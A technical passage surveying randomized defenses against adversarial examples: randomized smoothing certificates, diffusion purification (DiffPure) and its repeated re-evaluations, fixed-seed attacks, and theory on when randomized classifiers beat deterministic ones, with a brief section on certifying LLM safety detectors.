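On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel value by 255, or a thousand of them by 8 each. The defender gives up 19 percentage points of clean accuracy to guarantee correct labels for 37% of images against changes of that size. Smoothing is therefore still subject to the general tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but the robustness it provides remains when the votes become stable.

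The guarantee also takes a great deal of computation, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on p_A, which gives each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, so σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.0.

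Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force the classifier to abstain, even within the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

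Recent work has tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that no single σ performs well at both small and large radii. Its method predicts a σ for each image, and the guarantee still holds as long as σ is constant around that image. On CIFAR-10 the method performed well across the range of radii and added 60% to the computation at prediction time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model whose denoising steps adapt to the image, and reports gains in certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ2 perturbations.

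For ℓ1 perturbations, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this approximation, so the Laplace-bridged certificates may be less secure.

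Other researchers avoid sampling altogether. *LipNeXt* (2026) develops networks with deterministic guarantees and argues that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because it has a small rate of false certificates, typically below 0.1%.

### Whether the robustness was already there

In their blog post, Gao and colleagues call randomized smoothing the only exception they know of among stochastic preprocessing defenses against white-box attackers, because it can "certify the inherent robustness of a given decision". In the appendix to their paper, they maintain that stochastic preprocessing cannot provide inherent robustness, which they contrast with the robustness that adversarial training produces. On this view, smoothing measures robustness that already exists.

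The reply is correct for classifiers with a flat boundary, such as the one in Gao and colleagues' theorem, because smoothing leaves them unchanged. It does not hold in general if "a given decision" means F's decision. At 0.95 in the strip example, a move of just over 0.05 changes F's decision, but the certificate guarantees the smoothed classifier's decision for moves up to 0.62. The certificate therefore cannot be measuring robustness that F already had. If "a given decision" means the smoothed classifier's decision, the reply is true but does not support the claim that preprocessing adds nothing, because noise and voting created the classifier that has the robustness.

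On a more charitable reading, F must already label most noisy copies correctly, and one could call this an inherent form of robustness. That would fit the appendix's advice to combine randomness with something inherently robust. But accuracy under random noise is much easier to achieve than accuracy under attack, and F in the strip example has only the first, so the vote adds robustness that F lacks. Cohen and colleagues note that smoothing converts accuracy under noise into robustness, and so replaces an unsolved problem with ordinary supervised learning.

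*Position* (2025) describes smoothing certificates as guarantees of invariance under additive perturbations. This is invariance to the attacker's changes, whereas Gao and colleagues define invariance with respect to the defender's changes. In the strip example, the vote makes the smoothed classifier more invariant to the attacker's changes than F was.

Gao and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that unpredictability protects a classifier. With unlimited votes, the output of g is no longer random, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows g completely. The benefit comes from averaging over noise, which raises the separate question of whether a defender could fix the noise in advance.

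Their experiments with Gaussian noise do not contradict the certificates either. They attacked with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the ImageNet table. If every value changes by the same amount, a certified radius of 0.5 covers only about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificates therefore cover much smaller changes than most tests of preprocessing defenses allow, so attacks can become more successful after noise training, as they did on CIFAR-10, even while the certified radius grows.

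### Certified lower limits for text defenses

Research on language models gives another reason to want certificates. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues attacked randomized text defenses and got implausibly high robustness figures. They concluded that evaluators also need a certified lower bound, so that the true robustness lies between two known values.

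Chen and colleagues' certificates apply to safety detectors, which classify a request as harmful or safe. The defense randomly changes some of the request's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the smoothed detector averages the base detector's scores over all the possible results. They measure an attacker's change by the number of tokens it replaces, and ask how low the average score could fall on a request the attacker has altered, given the average on the original.

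As in the Gaussian case, the answer comes from finding the worst base detector consistent with the known average. Each possible noisy text has one probability under the original request and another under the altered one. The worst detector gives high scores to texts that are common under the original and rare under the altered version. Chen and colleagues show that finding this detector is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with items of different weights and values. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, sorting the texts by the ratio of the two probabilities solves it. If the detector outputs only yes or no, each text counts fully or not at all, which can give a stronger guarantee. With Gaussian noise, the same method reproduces Cohen and colleagues' result.

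A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. One based on Llama-3-8B had an average of 6.41, but the attacker in that setting could change only a limited part of the text, so the figures can't be used to rank the two models. Both guarantees are small compared with the length of most requests. They may also understate the true robustness, as the certificate did in the strip example.

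Smoothing is harder to extend beyond detectors, whose yes-or-no answers are easy to count. A language model's free-form replies seldom repeat word for word, so there may be no majority answer to certify. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing was designed for classification and typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per certificate.

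## What remains when the random seed is fixed

A computer generates random noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. A defender can therefore make a randomized defense deterministic by resetting the seed before every prediction. In a fixed-seed evaluation, the attacker knows this noise and tailors the perturbation to it. Any remaining robustness can't come from unpredictability, so comparing the result with an ordinary evaluation helps separate the effect of the randomness from that of the rest of the defense. The method also works at perturbation limits such as 8/255, which are far too large for the certificates of randomized smoothing.

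### Three defenses with fixed noise

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues built deterministic versions of three CIFAR-10 defenses and ran PGD against both versions of each, using the code its designers had published.

The deterministic version of randomized smoothing uses the same set of noise patterns for every prediction. It matched the random version's accuracy under attack once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input, whereas the original work used 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions at several nearby points. Fixing the noise invalidates the robustness certificate, so in principle this version should be easier to attack, but their attack was no more successful against it. A likely reason is that a vote over enough copies gives nearly the same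 result whichever noise patterns the defender uses, so an attacker who knows the patterns gains little over one who knows only the noise distribution.

The second defense uses an energy-based model. It adds noise once and then refines the image without further randomness, whereas the defense of Hill and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step. The random and fixed versions of the second defense were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested.

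The third defense was DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed seed, and 83% when it alternated between two seeds. With three seeds, its accuracy matched that of the random version. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise, not from the noise being random.

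They also recommend deterministic versions because these are easier to test without gradients. Their method takes a slice of the image space with one to six dimensions, tries every point on a grid in that slice, and checks whether PGD finds the same vulnerable images. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 starting points found every vulnerable image that any of the searches found. On the discontinuous activation defense, the grid found 95% of the vulnerable images found by any search, while PGD found 63% with one starting point and 91% with 20. PGD missed the others because the gradients did not lead to their adversarial examples.

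### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure places one in front of an ordinary classifier without retraining either one. It processes an image in four steps.

1. It scales the image x down slightly and adds Gaussian noise z, which gives √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z. The number ᾱ sets the balance between image and noise.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the result, and the defense subtracts a small part of that estimate.
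3. The defense adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 150 times for ImageNet.
4. The classifier labels the final image.

For CIFAR-10, ᾱ is about 0.9, so the noise from step 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.16 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is about five times the usual attack limit of 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the image's content. The standard type of diffusion model, DDPM, adds noise throughout. A faster type, DDIM, omits the fresh noise in step 3, so the initial noise is its only source of randomness.

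Gao and colleagues could not test their prediction that a perfect denoiser would remove the protection. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on one of their graphics cards, and a single ImageNet image exceeded its memory. They instead objected that the attacks in DiffPure's original evaluation might have been inadequate because they used only 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws each. They also objected that the evaluation did not look for altered images that the diffusion model would treat as natural and pass to the classifier with the perturbation intact.

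Later measurements show that a real denoiser returns neither the image it received nor the clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals. It was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards, and purification had much the same effect on images with random perturbations. The purified image usually keeps the right label. Accuracy on clean images was 86% with purification, compared with 94.8% for the classifier alone.

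### From 70.64% to about 46%

DiffPure's first published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with ε at 8/255, was 70.64%. Most later corrections to this figure concern how the attack computes gradients. Computing a gradient through 100 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the original evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

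Lee and Kim had the attacker approximate the denoising process with a shorter one whose gradient they could compute directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct gradients. Accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA, which avoids the purifier's gradient.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced part of AutoAttack's weakness to a bug. Its version for randomized defenses accepted a perturbation as soon as it caused a misclassification on one draw, even if the perturbation failed on most others. Selecting perturbations by their success over 20 draws lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three further obstacles for AutoAttack: memory, the amount of randomness, and gradients that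 vanish or explode over many steps. Its attack processes the denoising steps in segments to save memory and adds a loss term that rewards disrupting the reconstruction of the image.

*ADBM* (2024) computed the exact gradient of the whole process by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. With many steps and draws, this lowered accuracy to 45.83%, close to the figure Lee and Kim had reached with an approximation.

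| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| original evaluation, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack with direct gradients | 63.60% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws per step | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, PGD with exact gradients and many draws | 45.83% |

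About 25 points of the original figure therefore came from weak attacks. Nie and colleagues had argued that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking, because Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients, did not break it. This was weak evidence because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, randomness also obstructs black-box attacks, so a failed black-box attack does not show that the gradients are sound. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise attribute much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients.

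Even 46% is far above the undefended classifier's accuracy of zero under the same kind of attack. Given the repeated corrections, it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy would survive an even stronger attack. Evaluating the defense with a fixed random seed is one way to investigate.

### Attackers who know the noise

Liu and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the noise in a DDPM version of DiffPure. Its clean accuracy was 85.94%.

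| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| none | 47.27% |
| the initial noise | 45.41% |
| the noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise hardly helps the attacker, which counts against explanations that credit this noise with the protection. Nie and colleagues argued that it makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, and Gao and colleagues also treat it as the step that adds robustness. Accuracy falls below 20% only when the attacker knows all the noise. The DDIM version fits this pattern, since its initial noise is its only randomness and it lost almost all its robustness to an attacker who knew that noise.

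Liu and Wei fixed all the noise as well, using a similar DDPM model and exact gradients. Accuracy was 71.9% under PGD without averaging, 59.3% under PGD with 15 draws per step, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. On ImageNet, with ε at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%, but they used BPDA there because exact gradients would have taken too long.

The fall from 71.9% to 23.7% overstates how much the randomness helps, because the 71.9% was measured with an attack that doesn't account for randomness. Starting from the attack with averaging, the difference is 36 points. In Liu and colleagues' results, it is 30 points. They also attacked the random version with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, which reduced its accuracy to 41.02% and the difference to 24 points, though a longer fixed-seed attack might also lower the fixed-seed accuracy of 16.80%.

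### Why the fixed-seed results differ

DiffPure kept about three quarters of its accuracy under attack when Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed, but only about a third in the two later studies. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap.

Attack strength is the most likely explanation. The random version had 88% accuracy under the attack that Lucas and colleagues used, which is higher than the original 70.64%. Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy at 89.26%, so the attack probably had almost no effect. A weak attack can also miss most of the adversarial examples in the fixed-seed version. In that case, the 67% accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack would lower, and we can infer little from the ratio of 67 to 88 about where the robustness comes from.

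Gradients contribute to the same problem. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, whose adjoint gradients had produced the 74.38% figure in Lee and Kim's comparison. Liu and Wei chose a model with discrete steps to avoid numerical solver errors.

The studies may also have fixed different sources of noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its denoising steps also add noise. If resetting the seed left that later noise random, their test was closer to the second row of the table above, where accuracy barely changed. But the accuracy they measured fell by 21 points even under a weak attack, which suggests that resetting the seed fixed more than the initial noise.

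None of the three studies varies these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unresolved. The later figures better indicate how DiffPure performs against an attacker who knows the noise, because they are based on exact gradients. The earlier results for smoothing are less doubtful, since smoothing has no long chain of denoising steps and its gradients are easy to compute.

### Compression of small differences

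An accuracy of 17% or 24% is low, but the undefended classifier has none. Some part of purification must therefore correct mistakes even when it is fully predictable. Liu and Wei explain this part by how much the purifier shrinks small differences between images. Let f_θ be the purifier with its noise fixed at θ, and let δ be a small perturbation. The compression rate is

CR = ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_θ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

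If the rate is 0.25, purification leaves two neighbouring images a quarter as far apart as they were. An attack limited to 8/255 then affects the classifier roughly as one limited to 2/255 would if it were centred on the purified image instead of the original.

This makes it possible to predict accuracy under a fixed-seed attack without attacking the purifier. The prediction combines two measurements by Liu and Wei: the average compression rate for random perturbations, and how large a perturbation the ordinary classifier could withstand around purified images. The table shows the results for three versions of the defense, each with 100 denoising steps.

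| Version | Clean accuracy | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard (DDPM) | 85.5% | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| no initial noise | 87.2% | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| no noise while denoising (DDIM) | 87.5% | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are in the right order and within about six points. As expected, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 150 lowers the standard version's compression rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raises its accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.3%.

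These results conflict with the account by Gao and colleagues, in which the protection disappears without the noise. With the noise fixed, adding it shrinks differences by only about 10%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the denoising steps. The version that skips the initial noise is both more accurate and more robust than the standard one. Denoising can therefore add robustness by itself, as it did in Hill and colleagues' purifier.

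The shrinkage is uneven, however. Liu and Wei show that a diffusion model compresses changes that natural images rarely contain and largely preserves those that resemble natural variation. This supports the objection by Gao and colleagues that some perturbations might pass through the purifier intact. For example, *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack from *DiffBreak* reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0% by making smooth, low-frequency changes that stay close to the statistics of natural images. The attack does not follow the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the result can't be compared directly with the 46% at 8/255.

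If denoising provides real protection, training the denoiser to remove perturbations should increase it. Liu and colleagues tried this by mixing adversarial perturbations into the diffusion model's training noise. Under the 200-step attack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%, while its clean accuracy went from 89.26% to 89.94%. Robustness also improved against an attacker who knew the noise. In another experiment, they left the model unchanged and added randomness to the denoising steps. Accuracy under their standard attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.25%.

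The added randomness produced the tradeoff that Gao and colleagues describe, whereas the better denoiser improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. This is consistent with their argument, since the denoiser's new training is a form of adversarial training, which they accept as a source of inherent robustness. But here the robustness comes from a preprocessing step in front of an unchanged classifier.

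### Stable labels, unstable gradients

Purification can also keep labels stable while gradients vary widely. DiffPure's labels are fairly stable, since two draws must both be right on at least 72% of clean images if each is right on 86%. The purified images, however, vary a great deal. When Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise, the resulting changes had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and altered the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The internal noise accounted for about 170 times as much variation in the output as the small differences between inputs did.

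The attacker's gradients vary with the seed. Liu and Wei computed perturbations for the same image under two different seeds and found an average correlation of 0.08, so the perturbations were almost unrelated. When they tested a perturbation made for one seed on another, accuracy remained at 77.4%. A model can therefore give clean images the same labels under different seeds but have very different weaknesses under each.

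EOT is meant to deal with such variation, but averaging over 15 draws raised the correlation with the fixed-seed perturbation only to 0.17. Liu and Wei explain the effect of this low correlation with a geometric model in which, for a given image and draw, the classifier's label changes soonest in one direction. A perturbation succeeds if it goes far enough in that direction, and movement in other directions has little effect. A perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 moves only 17% as far in that direction as an ideal perturbation of the same length, so it succeeds only on images that are already very close to the decision boundary.

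They tested the model on the ordinary classifier by gradually turning random perturbations toward an adversarial one. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at some point in the turn, as the model implies. Against the purifier, attacks with a higher correlation were more successful. But every attack made without knowledge of the noise had a correlation below 0.2, so the relationship is untested for correlations between 0.2 and 1.

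Liu and Wei use these results to divide the measured robustness of a purifier into two parts:

measured robustness = robustness with known noise + randomness residual.

They consider the first part genuine, and compression accounts for it. The residual is the accuracy added by the attacker's ignorance of the noise, which they attribute to gradient masking. In their results for PGD with averaging, the 59.3% accuracy divides into 23.7% for the first part and a residual of 35.6 points.

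The reported correlations show that better averaging could close only part of this gap. Let u_θ be the fixed-seed perturbation for draw θ, scaled to length 1. The average correlation between any unit vector v and these perturbations is v · E[u_θ], which cannot exceed the length of E[u_θ]. The square of that length is the average correlation between two independent draws, here 0.08. Even with unlimited draws to average over, an attacker therefore cannot find a single perturbation whose average correlation with the fixed-seed perturbations exceeds √0.08, or about 0.28.

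Liu and colleagues observed the same kind of limit in practice. As they increased the number of draws, the EOT attack became more similar to the fixed-seed attack and accuracy fell, but both changes slowed. An attacker can improve on 0.17 but not get close to 1. The attack may still succeed despite this limit, because each draw may have several adversarial directions and PGD finds only one of them.

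### Two different attackers

Whether the residual counts as robustness depends on which attacker the defender has in mind. Write correct(x′, θ) = 1 if the defense labels x′ correctly with draw θ, and 0 otherwise. If the attacker sees the draw before choosing a perturbation δ, the defense's true accuracy is

A_known = average over x and θ of [ min over δ of correct(x + δ, θ) ].

A white-box attacker who can't see the draw has to choose one perturbation for all of them:

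A_unknown = average over x of [ min over δ of ( average over θ of correct(x + δ, θ) ) ].

The only difference is the order of the minimum and the average over θ. The attacker who sees the draw could always use the other attacker's perturbation, and can often find a better one, so A_known is never higher than A_unknown. An EOT attack tries one particular perturbation for each image, which may not be the best. The accuracy it leaves is therefore at least A_unknown:

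A_known ≤ A_unknown ≤ accuracy under an EOT attack.

Liu and Wei's residual covers this whole range, so it includes two gaps. The gap between A_known and A_unknown is real protection against an attacker who cannot see the random draw. The gap between A_unknown and the EOT result arises because the attack fails to find the best perturbation, which is gradient masking in the usual sense.

Suppose a defense has two equally likely draws, and one perturbation of an image fools the first draw while another fools the second. If no perturbation fools both, an attacker who knows the draw always succeeds and one who doesn't can succeed only half the time, so the 50% accuracy under EOT is correct. If some perturbation does fool both draws but the attack misses it, EOT still gives 50%, although the true accuracy is zero. A fixed-seed evaluation gives zero in both cases, so it can't be used to check whether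 the EOT figure is correct.

Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as real protection. They prepared an attack against 128 sets of noise at once, all known to the attacker, and found that it increased the classifier's loss much less than an attack on a single known set. They conclude that randomness improves robustness even when the attacker knows every option. The experiment suggests that the sets have different weaknesses, but the attack took only one gradient step from each clean image. A longer search might find a perturbation that works against most of the 128 sets.

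There is also evidence for masking. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws makes EOT attacks ineffective because the gradients from different purifications conflict. Their attack concentrates on vulnerable purifications, which can make sense for an attacker who wants the highest success rate over random draws. If 70% of the draws share a weakness and the other 30% have no weakness in common with them, the best perturbation ignores the 30%, whereas an average includes them. *DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* also object to testing only one purification of each attacked image, since an attacker may be able to submit the image more than once.

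Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack because it optimizes a perturbation for the average of many draws and then tests it on a single new one. That description is fair when EOT is compared with a fixed-seed attack, but an attacker who cannot see the draw can do no better than target performance over the whole distribution. EOT's real weakness is that it averages the loss, which is only a substitute for the share of draws on which the model misclassifies the image.

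The fixed-seed attacker is realistic in some settings, such as when the attacker has learned the defender's seed or random-number generator, a case Liu and colleagues mention. A defender who draws fresh, secret noise for each prediction does not face this attacker, so the 17% and 24% are too pessimistic as estimates for that defender. They are not proven minimums either, since a better fixed-seed attack could lower them. The guarantee from Pinot and colleagues applies to DiffPure, which begins with Gaussian noise, but a perturbation of 8/255 on every pixel value is so large compared with this noise that the guaranteed accuracy is zero. For the white-box attacker on CIFAR-10, the experiments establish an upper limit of about 46% on accuracy.

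The two attackers become equivalent if the defender averages over enough purifications, as Hill and colleagues do, because the output then no longer depends on the random draw. Liu and colleagues similarly note that averaging over random noise may make a classifier's loss change gradually from one image to the next, but that the noise alone does not. DiffPure labels an image after a single purification, so the classifier is exposed to any weaknesses of that draw. Averaging would require many runs of a process that already takes 100 steps per image.

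## Randomness that causes disagreement only on attacked inputs

Contrary to the dilemma's assumption, a defense whose labels vary from draw to draw can still label ordinary inputs correctly if the draws agree on clean inputs and disagree only on altered ones. Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label an image x correctly. One small perturbation fools f₁ and another fools f₂, but none within the limit fools both. Either classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack on x. If the defender picks one of them at random for each prediction, any single perturbation fails at least half the time, so accuracy under attack is 50%. The defender loses no clean accuracy, because both classifiers label the unaltered x correctly.

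Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which two players each choose a side of a coin, one hoping to match and the other to differ. They study mixtures, which draw one deterministic classifier at random for each prediction. Stochastic preprocessing is a mixture too, because each value of θ turns F into a different deterministic classifier. They prove that

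accuracy of the mixture under attack = average accuracy of its members under attack + matching penny gap.

For each input, the gap is the probability of drawing a member that some perturbation could fool, minus the highest probability that any single perturbation fools the drawn member. In the example, it is 1 − ½ = ½. The gap equals A_unknown − A_known, the real protection that a defender gains from hiding the draw.

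A mixture is more accurate under attack than its best member only if the gap is larger than the difference between the best member's accuracy and the members' average. If two equally likely networks each withstand attacks on 50% of images, and 10% of all images are in the matching penny configuration, the mixture's accuracy under attack is 55%.

The gap can take any value from 0 to 1. At the upper extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe infinitely many linear classifiers whose boundaries surround an input, each just within the attacker's reach but in a different direction. Each can be fooled, but no perturbation fools more than one, so a random choice among them is right almost every time. At the lower extreme are classifiers with parallel boundaries, where a perturbation that fools the most resistant of the vulnerable classifiers also fools the other vulnerable ones. The one-dimensional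 task in Gao and colleagues' theorem is of this kind, because each draw of noise only moves a threshold along a line, so hiding the draw could not have helped in their example.

### Three results for two classes

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) began the theoretical case for mixtures in *Randomization matters*. They describe a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker then chooses a perturbation for each input, with a penalty on either the number of inputs moved or the distance moved. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better in this game. The defender builds that mixture by adding a second classifier, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the first.

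In one of their illustrations, which uses a small set of points, attacks succeed on eight points against the most accurate classifier and on seven after adversarial training. Against the mixture, two of the original eight attacks still always succeed, six succeed half the time, and attacks on three new points also succeed half the time. The average loss is therefore 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) remove the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. They prove that this game always has an approximate mixed equilibrium, a pair of random strategies that neither side can improve on by more than an arbitrarily small amount. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, with half at 0 labeled −1 and a quarter each at −1 and 1 labeled +1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ outputs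 +1 only below −½, and f₂ outputs +1 only above ½.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone, or f₂ alone | 75% | 0% |
| f₁ or f₂ at random | 75% | 25% |
| +1 if either answers +1 | 100% | 0% |
| +1 only if both answer +1 | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows are from Meunier and colleagues. An attacker who moves an input from 0 must choose between −1 and 1, and each choice fools only one of the classifiers. The last two rows follow from the same set-up and show the limits of the advantage. The classifier in the last row never outputs +1, because f₁ and f₂ never both output +1 on the same input, yet it withstands twice as many attacks as the mixture.

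Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as accurate under attack. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier outputs +1 at x. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs +1 when h(x) exceeds α. The randomized classifier's accuracy under attack is no higher than the average accuracy under attack of these deterministic classifiers, so at least one of them must match or exceed it.

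With two equally likely members, only two such rules exist, "either" and "both". Suppose the attacker can fool each member separately but not both together. If the true label is +1, the "either" rule is always right and the "both" rule can be fooled. If the true label is −1, the reverse holds. Averaging the two rules gives the mixture's 50%, and the last two rows of the table likewise average to the second row.

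The theorem doesn't address whether a classifier can keep its clean accuracy at the same time. In Meunier and colleagues' example, a deterministic classifier can protect the inputs at 0 only by answering −1 everywhere from −1 to 1, which mislabels all the other inputs. To protect an input at −1 or 1, it must answer +1 at 0, which mislabels the inputs there. Any deterministic classifier with some accuracy under attack therefore has at most 50% clean accuracy, so none can match the mixture's 75% clean accuracy and 25% accuracy under attack. But a defender who judges classifiers by a weighted sum of the two accuracies gains nothing from the mixture, because its score is the average of the two rules' scores.

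When the randomness is input noise, h(x) is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels +1, so the threshold rule is randomized smoothing with a threshold of α instead of one half. The result then implies that, with two classes, smoothing at a suitable threshold is at least as robust as classifying a single noisy copy.

### Which deterministic classifiers are allowed

These results look contradictory because in one a mixture beats any deterministic classifier, and in the other a deterministic classifier matches any mixture. One difference is the attacker's penalty for moving an input. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and a successful attack is worth 1. Against the mixture in the two-classifier example, an attack succeeds half the time but always incurs the penalty, for a net gain of 0.3. Against the two deterministic rules, the attacker gains 0.8 from one and nothing from the other,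 or 0.4 on average. The averaging argument therefore fails, because against a mixture the attacker incurs the penalty even when an attempt fails. A white-box attacker with only a perturbation limit faces no such penalty. *Randomization matters* acknowledges that without the penalty the attacker can push two overlapping bell curves toward the boundary and leave the defender with no useful reply, as in Gao and colleagues' task.

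The more important difference is which deterministic classifiers the mixture is compared with. Randomness can help if the comparison is limited to linear classifiers. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, one input of class 1 has weight ½ and three inputs of class 0 have weight ⅙ each. No single line achieves more than 66.7% accuracy under attack, but choosing at random between the two best lines achieves 75%.

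The two lines can be combined into a classifier that answers 1 only if both lines do (the "both" rule) or one that answers 1 if either does (the "either" rule). Each line must classify the class 1 input correctly under attack, since an error there would lower accuracy by 50 points. The "both" rule therefore classifies that input correctly too, and it avoids every error that only one line makes. The "either" rule fails wherever one of the lines does, so its accuracy is at most 66.7%. The two rules average 75%, so the "both" rule reaches at least 83.3%. However, its boundary has a corner, so it is not a linear classifier.

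Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a general condition under which mixing two-class classifiers from a family never improves on the best one in the family. The condition is that for any two members, the family also contains the classifier that answers 1 where either does and the classifier that answers 1 where both do. The family of all possible two-class classifiers meets this condition, but the family of linear classifiers doesn't.

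Two neural networks joined by a "both" rule form a larger network that runs both parts for every prediction, while a mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, mention this saving in computation as a reason for interest in mixtures where computing resources are limited. The saving is a reason to prefer a mixture to an equally robust ensemble, but it does not make the mixture harder to fool.

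### Three classes

The two-class theorem holds because a rule can favour one class wherever an altered input might have come from either, which protects every input of that class. With many classes, favouring one leaves all the others unprotected. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised classifier can then outperform every possible deterministic one.

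Their simplest case has three equally common inputs, one from each of three classes, each √2 (about 1.41) from the other two. The attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to about 0.78, so the points they can reach from each input form a ball of that radius. Any two balls overlap, because twice 0.78 is more than 1.41. No point lies in all three, because that would require a radius of at least 0.82.

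A deterministic classifier must give each point in an overlap a single label. If that label is right for one of the two inputs, the attacker can fool the classifier on the other. Since every pair overlaps, the classifier can protect only one of the three inputs, so its accuracy under attack is at most 33.3%.

A randomized classifier can return each of the two possible labels half the time in an overlap, and always return the input's own label in the rest of its ball. Every perturbation of every input then fails at least half the time, so accuracy under attack is 50%. No classifier can do better. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the accuracies on the three inputs, then

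q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1,

because the probabilities of two labels at a shared point cannot add up to more than 1. Adding the three inequalities gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1.5, or an average of 50%.

None of the original inputs lies in another's ball, so the randomized classifier labels all of them correctly on every draw. Its labels vary only at points that an attacker has to create. If the three balls shared a point, the probabilities of the three labels there would sum to at most 1, and randomizing would give no more than 33.3% accuracy under attack.

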